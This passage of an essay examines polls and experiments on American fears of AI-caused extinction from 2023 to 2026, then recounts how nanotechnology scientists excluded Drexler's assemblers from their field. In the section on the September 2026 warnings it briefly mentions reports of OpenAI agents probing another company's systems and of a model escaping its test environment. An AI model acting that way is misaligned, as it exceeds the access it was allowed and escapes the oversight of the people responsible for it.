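A one-sided warning usually makes catastrophe seem somewhat more likely, but it rarely convinces sceptics. The two largest rises in estimates come from studies without a control group. Those studies also gave people more material than the single paragraph AI Impacts used, so the table cannot show how much of the difference comes from the design. The few results with counterarguments suggest that they can cancel or even reverse the effect of a warning.

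Some beliefs about AI are harder to change. In a 2024 survey experiment, researchers told different groups of Americans that AI capable of replacing human workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The date made little difference to how much people worried about losing their jobs, and one of the researchers, Anil Menon, called their beliefs "stubborn" in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. People know a lot about their own jobs, but most have thought little about human extinction.

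None of the studies in the table followed up with participants weeks later, and no randomised study from 2025 or 2026 is known to have done so. Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects last. If half the effect lasted among its own participants, their average estimate would settle at about 17%, up from 13.5% at the start. Zaller and Feldman's account also predicts some fading, because people questioned straight after a talk still have its arguments fresh in their minds. A month later they may have other things in mind, unless the news has reminded them of the danger.

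## What polls on AI and human extinction found from 2023 to 2026

Experiments on warnings about AI last a few minutes or an evening. Polls can show whether concern persists in ordinary life, but only if pollsters ask the same question over several years. According to Our World in Data, a website that charts long-run trends, comparable long-run opinion data on AI are rare because most surveys cover a single moment.

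### Three years of one question

YouGov has the longest series of American polls on AI and extinction. In April 2023 it asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat). The share fell to 43% that November (YouGov, 2023), 39% in March 2024 (YouGov, 2024) and a low of 36% at the end of 2024. It rose to 43% by June 2025 (YouGov, 2025) and 45% in spring 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

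Several of the same polls also asked whether AI's effects on society would be positive or negative:

| Date | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Expect AI's effects on society to be negative |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | – |
| November 2023 | 43% | – |
| March 2024 | 39% | 42% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 43% | 47% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | 46% |

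Most of these polls had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of roughly four points, so two results have to differ by nearly six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The fall from 46% to 36% and the rise from 36% to 45% are clearly real, but the smaller changes could be noise. Comparing only the first and last readings, three years apart, would miss both the fall and the rise.

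News coverage may partly explain why concern was high in the first poll. Shortly before it, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI development. If people base their survey answers on whatever reasons come to mind, as Zaller and Feldman argue, concern should fade once the news stops covering such a letter. That would explain the decline, though no pollster checked what respondents remembered.

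The evidence is poor for the rival explanation that people became less afraid as they got used to AI. Use of AI tools grew while concern was falling, but concern later rose even as use kept growing, from 59% of Americans in late 2024 to about 65% in spring 2026. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, which was also above average.

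The two columns of the table mostly moved together. Some people may answer the extinction question based on how they feel about AI in general, as the affect heuristic would predict, or the same news may have changed both answers. Five pairs of readings are too few to tell which explanation is right.

Gallup's survey with Bentley University shows a similar dip to YouGov's, though its turning point came somewhat later. Gallup (2026) describes two years of improving attitudes to AI, followed by a cooling in 2026. According to Semafor, the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40%.

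### A steadier series about daily life

Pew Research Center has been asking about AI for longer, though not about extinction. It asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 37% were more concerned than excited in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. The figure then barely changed, at 51%, 50% and, in June 2026, 52%.

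According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the 2021 question began by explaining that AI programs learn tasks humans typically do. Pew dropped the explanation in 2022, its only change to the wording, and the result moved by one point, so the change probably made little difference. The jump came between December 2022 and August 2023, the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

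Pew's figures show no dip. This may be partly because Pew asked the question in August 2024 and June 2025 and would have missed a low point in the winter between. The question also misses some changes, because a person who was already more concerned than excited can become more worried without changing their answer. But YouGov's figure had fallen seven points by March 2024, while Pew's barely moved, which suggests that the two questions measure different things.

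Older people disliked the spread of AI more than young adults did but feared extinction from it less. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those over 65. In August, Pew found that 42% of the under-30s and 61% of the over-65s were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Young adults were also more worried about human extinction in general, by 62% to 29%, when YouGov asked about it before naming any cause, so their answers about AI may partly reflect a more pessimistic view of the future.

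While Pew's average held steady, age groups also moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Jobs may be one reason for the change among the young. The share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Growing concern about AI therefore does not necessarily mean growing fear of extinction.

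### How wording changes the answer

Polls about AI and the end of humanity get very different results depending on their wording. The American online magazine The Argument reports the lowest recent figure in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). In that poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The 73% that Quinnipiac University Poll found in September 2026 is among the highest figures. Two other polls fall in between, one by Yahoo/YouGov from October 2025 and one by the London firm Public First for Politico, described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

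| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico poll in The Express Tribune, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
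| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

Quinnipiac's wording is the easiest to agree with. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 2% can be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and a threat to survival does not have to end in extinction. Similar wording already produced high figures in August 2023, when 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans told YouGov that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a report by a Florida radio station. In the same year, fewer than half were concerned that AI *would* end the human race. So Quinnipiac's 73% is not evidence that fear had suddenly spread.

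In the Politico poll, 17% of those who answered thought it almost certain that AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Together these groups make up nearly two-thirds of Americans, but the figure falls to 37% without those who chose "moderate". That word has no fixed meaning here, and some people may have chosen it because it sounded like a sensible middle position.

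The gap between 53% and 27% is harder to explain, since both figures are for people who called the outcome likely. Yahoo's poll covered adults and The Argument's covered registered voters, but that is unlikely to double the result. "Destroy humanity" is looser than "go extinct" and could also mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of what makes people human. People may also have had different timeframes in mind. In 2023, YouGov found that 18% of Americans thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years and 51% within a thousand. A pollster could test how much the wording matters by giving each version to a random half of the same sample.

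The 41% for "a technology" also looks odd because AI and nuclear weapons are both technologies. Anyone concerned about extinction from either should also be concerned about extinction from a technology, so the figure should be higher than the one for AI alone. It was four points lower, and although that gap could be chance, the figure was certainly not much higher. YouGov found the same puzzle in 2023, when 43% of people were concerned about the end of the human race in general but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it.

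YouGov called this the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. Strictly, that fallacy is about probability, and people had said how concerned they were. But a named cause is easier to picture, which should make it seem more real, according to the availability heuristic. Every poll that names AI probably records somewhat more concern as a result.

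### Question order, and what counts as a high number

Critics of the first YouGov poll in April 2023 suspected that its earlier questions had frightened people. Before asking about extinction, the pollsters had asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether people supported a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity".

YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 citizens a few days later to address these complaints. It moved the question about a pause to the end and dropped the one about intelligence. It first asked how likely humanity was to end from any cause, then asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes. People could answer that it was impossible for AI to end the human race, and YouGov did not ask the 10% who chose this answer how concerned they were. The share who said they were concerned was again 46%.

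This is reassuring, but it does not prove that question order has no effect. YouGov changed several things at once, and their effects could have cancelled out. Removing the mention of profound risks may have lowered concern, while asking several questions about the end of humanity may have raised it. The second sample was also too small to reliably detect a difference of two or three points.

The other causes on the list put the 46% for AI in context. Two-thirds of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about extinction from nuclear weapons, and the same share about world war. Pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%) also ranked above AI, while an act of God (42%), an asteroid (37%) and a global inability to have children (31%) ranked below it. A quarter of Americans were concerned about extinction from an alien invasion, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes, so some people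 evidently express concern about almost anything a pollster mentions. Concern about AI was well above that level. In August 2025, when YouGov (2025) asked people to choose up to three likely causes of extinction, 55% still chose nuclear war.

### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter for that month, public attention to AI risk surged. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, called for slower development of advanced AI, as did Elon Musk. President Trump dismissed the talk of existential risk.

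Pollsters began interviewing people within days. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September, and majorities of both Harris and Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a poll from the following days. Quinnipiac published its figures at the end of the month.

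Most of these polls can't show whether the warnings changed opinion, because they measured it only once and have no matching figure from August. Quinnipiac's 73%, for example, has no earlier reading to compare it with. On another Quinnipiac question, 44% of Americans thought in April 2025 that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. That share had risen to 55% by March 2026, as Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) records, and was 53% in September.

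The warnings therefore did not turn people against AI in general, at least not by the end of the month. This is weaker evidence about whether the warnings made people fear extinction, because a person can start to fear a catastrophe without expecting AI to make their own working day worse. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that the two kinds of belief can change separately.

YouGov's regular question about the end of the human race is a better test. If moderates fell between liberals (61%) and conservatives (44%) in YouGov's September 2026 poll, roughly half of Americans were concerned, compared with 45% in the spring. That would probably be the highest reading in the series. But the increase of about five points could be due to chance, and because the two polls were five months apart, some or all of it could have come over the summer.

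The September polls cannot separate people's reactions to the warnings from their reactions to AI incidents that were also in the news. Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" (agents are AI systems that act without a person directing each step). On the day it published the Politico figures, The Express Tribune ran a story about OpenAI agents that had looked for weaknesses in the systems of another company, Hugging Face, two months before a major hack. In August, before the warnings, Engagious had found that hearing about an OpenAI model escaping its test environment seemed to make catastrophe more plausible to its focus groups.

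YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in the same week as a series of warnings, found that worry rose in Britain too, so American party politics can hardly be the whole explanation. But the British finding concerns AI's impact in general, and it has the same weakness as the American ones, because worry had been growing in several surveys before September.

A stronger test would be to interview the same people before and after the warnings. A third round of Annenberg's panel survey in the autumn, with a question added about how much of the news people had followed, could have shown whether those who heard the warnings changed their minds more than those who did not. Some doubt would remain, because people who follow AI news closely may also react differently to other events.

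In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who said the technology could kill humanity really believed it, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products look more powerful or important. Nearly three-quarters of Americans had little or no trust in those leaders, so at least about a quarter must have thought them sincere and still distrusted them.

### Why so few people put AI first

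People who worry about AI rarely treat it as a political priority. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A full 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

These figures imply that of the 27% who thought extinction likely, only about one in 14 (two percentage points) also put AI near the top of their list. Among everyone else, about one in 18 did, and given the rounding, the two rates may be the same. Thinking that AI would probably wipe out humanity seems to have had almost no effect on whether people considered it a leading issue, and most people who ranked it that highly must have had other reasons.

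Some of the 27% may have answered without having a real opinion, which would produce such a gap. But people can also have real fears that they don't treat as political priorities. Respondents could name only two issues, so a voter who struggles to pay rent has to leave other concerns out. Most Americans told YouGov in 2023 that they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, but few would probably list nuclear weapons among their two main issues either.

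Another possibility is that voters see no use in raising the subject. In an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters from early 2026, respondents thought by 57% to 34% that AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, but they did not trust either party to handle the issues it would create (The Washington Times, 2026). A voter who thinks both candidates would handle AI equally badly has no reason to choose between them on that issue, even if the danger frightens them.

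Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives. The poll offers some support for this. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, and the exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. YouGov's spring 2026 survey also fits, since people have seen a fake video or know someone who fears for their job. It found that 18% of Americans were very concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 63% for misleading fake video and audio, 54% for loss of privacy and 45% for job replacement. Reinforcing social biases, the lowest of the 15 other harms listed, still reached 37%.

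Jain expects opinion to move quickly if the harm from AI becomes real, and compares the issue with abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they did not show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. The comparison works well for unemployment, which people can suffer and then vote about, but badly for extinction, because nobody could vote afterwards. Extinction risk could become a leading issue in the same way only if people reacted to a smaller accident as a sign of something worse.

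### Slowing AI, in polls and at the ballot box

Few people rank AI first, but many want it to go more slowly. When the September Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options for American AI companies, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

This preference predated the September warnings. In May 2025, 77% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). A year later, 71% thought AI was developing too fast, according to another YouGov survey reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

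Support for stopping AI development depends on what other options a poll offers. In Public First's poll for Politico, 48% chose the position that AI was good enough and development should pause to reduce risks, while 31% chose the position that development should continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits. Some who chose a pause would probably have preferred a slowdown if the poll had offered one, as Quinnipiac's did.

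Changing the arguments inside the question has had less effect. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three questions about a six-month pause. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question mentioned the technology leaders' letter and its fears, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research. Each group had only about 330 people, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The first poll had found 69% support using the same wording as the version with only the letter's fears, so the earlier questions or the fresh news about the letter may have mattered more than the arguments.

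Voting on a local measure is a more concrete act than supporting a slowdown in a survey, which people can do without giving anything up. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures, by CNBC's count, to restrict the construction of data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. Political Wire reported that month in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* that voters sided against the data centres almost everywhere. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

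The opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to the news outlet Capital B. These are problems that residents can see, from a building whose site they know. A town can also refuse a building, but it has no control over how quickly OpenAI trains its next model. Annenberg's panel had shown growing opposition to local data centres before the vote.

The form of the vote also helped. In an election for Congress, someone who worries about AI has to weigh it against prices, immigration and everything else the candidates stand for, so an issue that only 6% of voters put near the top may count for little. A ballot measure covers one subject, much like a poll question, so people can vote against a data centre without thinking data centres are the country's most important issue.

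The large majorities who favor slower AI development can matter politically even if they give the issue low priority. If a state held a referendum on limiting powerful AI systems, many voters who never list AI among their main issues might support the limit. But opponents would warn of lost jobs or Chinese competition, arguments the polls leave out, and the support found in surveys may shrink as voters hear them.

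The November results are weak evidence that fear of extinction wins votes. Campaigners tend to put measures on the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the 41 local contests are not representative of the country. Some voters may have opposed a data centre partly because they feared what AI would lead to, but people worried only about the water supply would have voted the same way.

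## How nanotechnology scientists separated their field from science fiction

Officials who want to know which risks are real usually ask scientists, who don't take every warning seriously. Nanotechnology is a well-documented example. Between 1986 and 2005, American scientists won large sums of public money for a field that the engineer Eric Drexler had made famous, and then excluded him from it.

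### Three uses of boundary-work

The sociologist Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, asked how scientists distinguish science from non-science in practice. Philosophers had long looked instead for a feature that all sciences share and nothing else has. In Gieryn's account, scientists doing boundary-work pick out whichever characteristics of science set it apart from a particular rival.

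Scientists sometimes do this to expand into areas that others control. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall wanted more authority and money for science, and competed with both the Church and engineers. He described science as useful and based on observed facts when arguing against the Church, and backed a proposal to have the nation pray for one hospital and compare its death rates before and after. But he described science as pure theory when arguing against engineers, who had built steam engines without much help from scientists.

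Scientists also draw boundaries around science to exclude rivals who claim to be scientists. In early 19th-century Edinburgh, George Combe promoted phrenology, the reading of character from the shape of the skull, and argued that anyone could check its claims. The city's anatomists replied that only specialists could judge them. Labels such as "pseudo" and "amateur" are also used to exclude rivals, and cryobiologists later excluded cryonics from their field in a similar way.

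Scientists also use boundary-work to protect their independence. In 1982 the Reagan administration wanted tighter controls on scientific publishing because it feared that the Soviet military was benefiting from American research. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences answered that universities produce basic knowledge, not instructions for building hardware, and blamed the leaks on spies and companies. Yet in the same report the panel reminded legislators that American technology depended on university science.

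Gieryn did not accuse any of these people of bad faith. Science is both pure and applied, so each description was true but incomplete. An idea excluded through boundary-work may also still be wrong. Phrenology was false, even though the Edinburgh anatomists who rejected it had positions to protect.

### How futurists made the word famous

Granqvist and Laurila (2011), in *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, traced nanotechnology in the United States from 1986 to 2005. They interviewed 16 officials, lobbyists, scientists and futurists, and read 52 newsletters from the Foresight Institute, the non-profit that Drexler founded with Christine Peterson in 1986. They also read 262 items from the journal *Science*, the transcripts of 12 congressional hearings and 327 news stories. Their evidence is weakest for the early years, for which they had to rely mainly on a newsletter that futurists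 edited and on what people remembered two decades later.

The first of their three phases runs to the early 1990s. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* warned about grey goo, but it also promised material abundance, far longer lives and the settlement of space. Drexler presented the technology as inevitable, so that society could only choose how to prepare for it. Drexler also traced the idea to a distinguished physicist, Richard Feynman. Most people had forgotten Feynman's 1959 after-dinner speech about manipulating matter on the scale of atoms until Drexler cited it in a 1981 article.

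Politicians listened to Drexler before scientists did. In 1992 he testified at a congressional hearing chaired by Al Gore and described molecular manufacturing as a cure for pollution. Most scientists had never heard of nanotechnology, and the few who knew of it considered it science fiction. They had some reason to, since many of the early newspaper stories about it were reviews of science fiction novels. Drexler's circle didn't object to the novels, which they thought helped spread the idea.

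In 1987 Britain's National Physical Laboratory had already offered funds for nanotechnology under a rival definition, which covered making and measuring things 0.1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in size. Under that definition, a chemist could be a nanotechnologist without believing in assemblers.

### How scientists adopted it

In the 1990s, the second phase in Granqvist and Laurila's account, scientists began using the word "nanotechnology". The most prominent was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Texas, who read *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later credited it with starting his work in nanotechnology. He gave keynote talks at Foresight conferences in 1995 and 1997. Between the two talks, he shared the Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, football-shaped molecules of carbon.

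Scientists had a financial reason to like the word "nanotechnology". A science lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that Congress was on course to double the budget for medical research while funding for physics, chemistry and engineering stagnated. Nanotechnology was a way to get elected officials excited about those subjects. In 1999 Smalley told Congress that the country was about to enter "a golden new era". A pioneering physicist later admitted that researchers seeking the money had been "hyping way beyond Drexler".

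In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which became a multibillion-dollar research programme. In his speech, he recalled Feynman's question about arranging atoms one by one, which Drexler had revived. The New Atlantis, an American magazine, argued in 2004 that politicians had Drexler's molecular manufacturing in mind, rather than products such as stain-resistant trousers, when they voted for the funding. The magazine was defending Drexler, and confirming its claim would require interviews with the legislators, but Clinton's wording is consistent with it.

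In 1998 Peterson complained that "wannabes looking for funding" had picked up the futurists' terminology. Foresight's members began to call their own goal "molecular nanotechnology" or "molecular manufacturing", and expected to have to change the name again.

### Grey goo reaches the public

Three months after Clinton's speech, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine. He warned that nanotechnology, together with other new technologies, could wipe out humanity. Because Joy was a leading computer engineer, scientists could not easily call him an enemy of technology. *Science* reported that nanotechnology researchers at first shrugged off such fears and later began to argue against them at meetings. "The research community needs to divorce itself from the lunatic fringe," said Steven Block, a biophysicist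 at Stanford.

The fear then spread well beyond readers of *Wired*. In Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, a swarm of tiny machines escapes from a laboratory. The publisher first printed nearly 1.6 million copies, and *Parade*, a newspaper supplement with a circulation of 36 million, ran a related article on whether tiny machines could rule the world. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that monitors new technologies, repeated the futurists' concerns in a report. Prince Charles was among those who then expressed alarm about grey goo.

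It is unclear how many ordinary people shared that alarm. Surveys at the time found that few feared nanotechnology, but Smalley drew some of his evidence from essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek" by hundreds of Houston schoolchildren. He read the 30 best. Nearly half of their writers assumed that self-replicating "nanobots" were possible, and he found most of them deeply worried. Pupils who wrote the best essays had probably read more about nanotechnology than their classmates, so their worries are weak evidence of what the public thought.

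European opposition to genetically modified food had recently led to bans, which showed scientists what public fear could do. They tried to turn attention to risks they considered plausible, especially that nanoparticles might be toxic. The futurists were still prominent in April 2003, when Peterson and the inventor Ray Kurzweil testified at a congressional hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology. Long-term dangers dominated the discussion, though the chemist Vicki Colvin spoke about the health effects of nanoparticles. That December, the government programme held a large workshop on the same subject, and no futurists took part. The workshop's report dealt with nanomaterials, education and unequal access to technology.

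Defining the field by size made this exclusion much easier, because by 2003 scientists in the field could disown assemblers as speculation without giving up anything they were working on. Public funding grew tenfold between 2000 and 2005 in both the United States and the European Union, but the Foresight Institute received none of the American government's money.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

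Smalley set out the chemical case against assemblers in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001. According to the subtitle, the "simple answer" to how soon Drexler's robots would arrive was "never."

In *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology*, the philosopher Otávio Bueno explains that Smalley began with a calculation showing why assemblers would have to copy themselves. About 30 grams of a typical product contains 6 × 10²³ atoms. A single assembler that placed a billion atoms a second would need 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 19 million years, to make it. But if each assembler consisted of a billion atoms, it could copy itself in one second. After 60 seconds of doubling, there would be 2⁶⁰ assemblers, about a billion billion, and together they could make 50 kilograms of product every second. This doubling would also make runaway assemblers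 dangerous.

Smalley then argued that no such machine could work. To control a chemical reaction, an assembler would have to hold every atom involved, using "fingers" that were themselves made of atoms. These fingers would be too fat to all fit around a reaction a nanometre across. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger would often not come off in the right place.

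Drexler replied in an open letter, which the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed with three further letters in December 2003. Baum (2003) introduced the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler denied that he had ever proposed such fingers. He argued that an assembler would position reactive molecules rather than individual atoms, and that the atoms in each molecule would stay in place because they are already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, and ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins, both work without fingers.

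Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but saw a problem whether or not the machine used water. The enzymes we know work in water, so a machine that used them could not build anything unstable in water, and living things cannot make silicon crystals, steel or titanium. A machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and Smalley asked Drexler to explain it.

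Drexler answered that the factories he had in mind would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and mechanical arms would bring molecules together in a chosen position and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules apart. An illustration he supplied shows how a tool might leave carbon behind without sticking to it. The tool pushes the carbon into a target molecule, twists a quarter turn to break one of its two bonds to the carbon, then pulls away to break the other.

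This did not satisfy Smalley. Pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, he wrote, but usually not the one you want. The atoms have to move along a particular path, and a simple mechanical arm cannot guide them all. Smalley expected the reactions that worked reliably this way to make up "a very, very short list".

Drexler responded to the dilemma by choosing the option without water, and pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond using reactions in solution or in vapour. Bueno thinks that he failed to answer either half and just retreated from chemistry to mechanics, which is too harsh. But Drexler didn't set out the full series of reactions needed to build a complete machine, and referred readers to his technical book *Nanosystems* instead. Smalley had asked how the chemistry would work, and Drexler mostly explained why no physical law forbade it.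 An engineer may think that explanation is enough to justify a research programme, though a chemist will still want to see the reactions.

### What they said about each other

Other parts of the letters had nothing to do with whether assemblers can exist. In the last letter, Smalley told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children". He asked other chemists to help reassure them that no such monster would ever exist, but a warning can be correct even if it frightens children. Smalley also wrote that because Drexler had not provided a working strategy, he implicitly agreed that the idea could not work. That doesn't follow, since an engineer can fail to design something that is possible.

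Some of Drexler's arguments had no bearing on whether a tool can leave a carbon atom in the right place. He too appealed to authority, citing 20 years of publications and a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and repeatedly invoking Feynman, whose reputation in physics was beyond dispute. He suggested that Smalley was attacking a straw man because nobody had found a valid criticism, and that Smalley feared for research funding. He also warned that a country that failed to develop molecular manufacturing would in effect be disarming.

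Smalley and Drexler both had reason to care about their audience. Smalley was the best-known scientific advocate of the government programme and believed talk of disaster threatened public support for it. Drexler wanted the programme to include molecular manufacturing, and twice asked for an independent scientific review. Smalley never responded to that request in the letters, although a review could have tested the chemical objections without either man needing to persuade the other.

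### Where the chemistry stands

Congress ordered a single study of whether "molecular self-assembly" could be used in manufacturing, according to the text of the law reproduced by the National Academies Press. In self-assembly, molecules join up by themselves, as many do in living cells, whereas Drexler wanted machines to put them in place. The study committee also decided to consider whether anyone could build complex systems with molecular precision, according to the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006).

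The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* summarises the review's findings. Self-assembly could produce simple materials and devices, but nobody had demonstrated it for complex ones, where errors become more likely. Foresight, which had an interest in the result, welcomed the call for experiments, but even by its account the review did not vindicate Drexler.

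Twenty years later, chemists can do some of what the two men argued about. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reports experiments at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, in which researchers added carbon atoms at chosen places on a clean silicon crystal and removed silicon atoms from it. They used specially made molecules as tools, together with a form of scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument precise enough to work on single atoms. A month earlier, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), which cites *Nanosystems*, had described building carbon structures on silicon coated with hydrogen.

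These results count against the broadest form of Smalley's objection. A tool can form a chosen bond by mechanical positioning, without an enzyme or water, and then release the carbon. Smalley's point about the short list of reliable reactions is still open, because the experiments involve only a few elements on carefully prepared surfaces. The researchers have not built an assembler, let alone one that copies itself. Smalley calculated that a single tool would need millions of years to make an ounce of anything, even at a billion atoms a second. Drexler was right that positional chemistry is possible, but nobody has shown that a factory could run on it, and Smalley may still be right that it can't.

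### How magazines made it a contest

A reader in 2003 could have accepted part of each man's case. The reader might have thought that tools could carry out a few reactions but never build a general-purpose machine, or that such a machine was possible but a century away. Another reader might have thought molecular factories were possible but grey goo was unlikely, since Drexler's factories contained no free-roaming replicators. The magazine instead presented a case "for and against" assemblers and asked whether they were physically possible.

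Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that magazines were partly responsible for the dispute between Drexler and Smalley. They use the term "para-scientific media" for publications that have close ties to scientific journals but also address experts in other fields. In their account, the editors and writers of these publications recruited the two men to reduce many uncertainties to two opposing views. The resulting controversy attracted readers and influenced policy and research.

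Drexler had posted the open letter before the magazines took up the disagreement, but their format favoured whoever had more standing. When a Nobel laureate in chemistry rejects a claim that an engineer with a think tank defends, an official who can't follow the chemistry will probably side with the laureate. Readers would have learned more about the risk if the magazines had asked several chemists which reactions might work and how often they would fail.

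Some magazines also signalled that scientists were more respectable than futurists. An article in MIT Technology Review said that Smalley's predictions were "no ravings from the latest trendy 'futurist'". It added that new tools for moving atoms, long the stuff of science fiction, were making such fantasies real. The subtitle of *The Once and Future Nanomachine* (2001), in *Scientific American*'s nanotechnology issue, said that biology outdid "futurists' most elaborate fantasies".

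### Borrowing from science fiction

Calling people's work "science fiction" is an easy way to exclude them from a field without identifying an error in their claims. In 1996 Gary Stix, a staff writer at *Scientific American*, compared Drexler's writing to the novels of Jules Verne and H. G. Wells. Stix raised a fair question about method, since Drexler relied on theory and computer models while most scientists in the field did experiments. But by comparing him to novelists, Stix also implied that Drexler was not doing science at all.

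In *Bridging the Gaps*, López (2004) points out that the field's official promoters told stories of the same kind. He compares *Engines of Creation* with a report edited by William Sims Bainbridge and Mihail Roco, a leading figure in the government's nanotechnology programme. The report came from a 2001 workshop sponsored by the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce. One contributor predicted that intelligent machines would end poverty. Another chapter proposed research on direct communication between brains, and the editors imagined humanity becoming like a single, interconnected brain.

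López argues that Drexler's book and the official report both use what critics of science fiction call a novum, a single invented change from which the rest of an imagined world follows. In Drexler's book the change is the assembler, and in the report it is the merging of nanotechnology with biology, computing and brain science. In both, the imagined world seems coherent because everything in it follows from that change, and the change seems inevitable because all of history appears to lead up to it. López worries that this leaves little for ethicists to discuss, since nobody can choose to avoid something inevitable.

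López takes no position on whether assemblers would work, and two forecasts can tell their stories in the same way without being equally likely. But if extravagance alone had decided what fell outside science, the official report would have been excluded too. Its contributors held positions in the institutions that funded the field, and their visions were overwhelmingly hopeful.

### Money or chemistry

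These events suggest that scientists in a new field attract money with a bold vision, then keep promoting its benefits but disown its dangers once those dangers threaten their funding. The Foresight Institute accused Smalley of this at the time, claiming he had attacked Drexler's ideas because Joy's essay endangered government funding.

A simpler explanation is that the scientists thought Drexler was wrong about chemistry. That would explain why some critics objected before there was much money to protect. The few scientists who knew of Drexler's ideas in the 1980s were already dismissive, and Garfinkel (1990), a reporter who had studied chemistry, challenged the technical details a decade before the government programme began. Smalley called the futurists' vision a fantasy in written testimony in 1999, before Joy's essay appeared. Scientists who cared only about funding would also have had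 little reason to draw attention to toxic nanoparticles, a danger that came from their own work.

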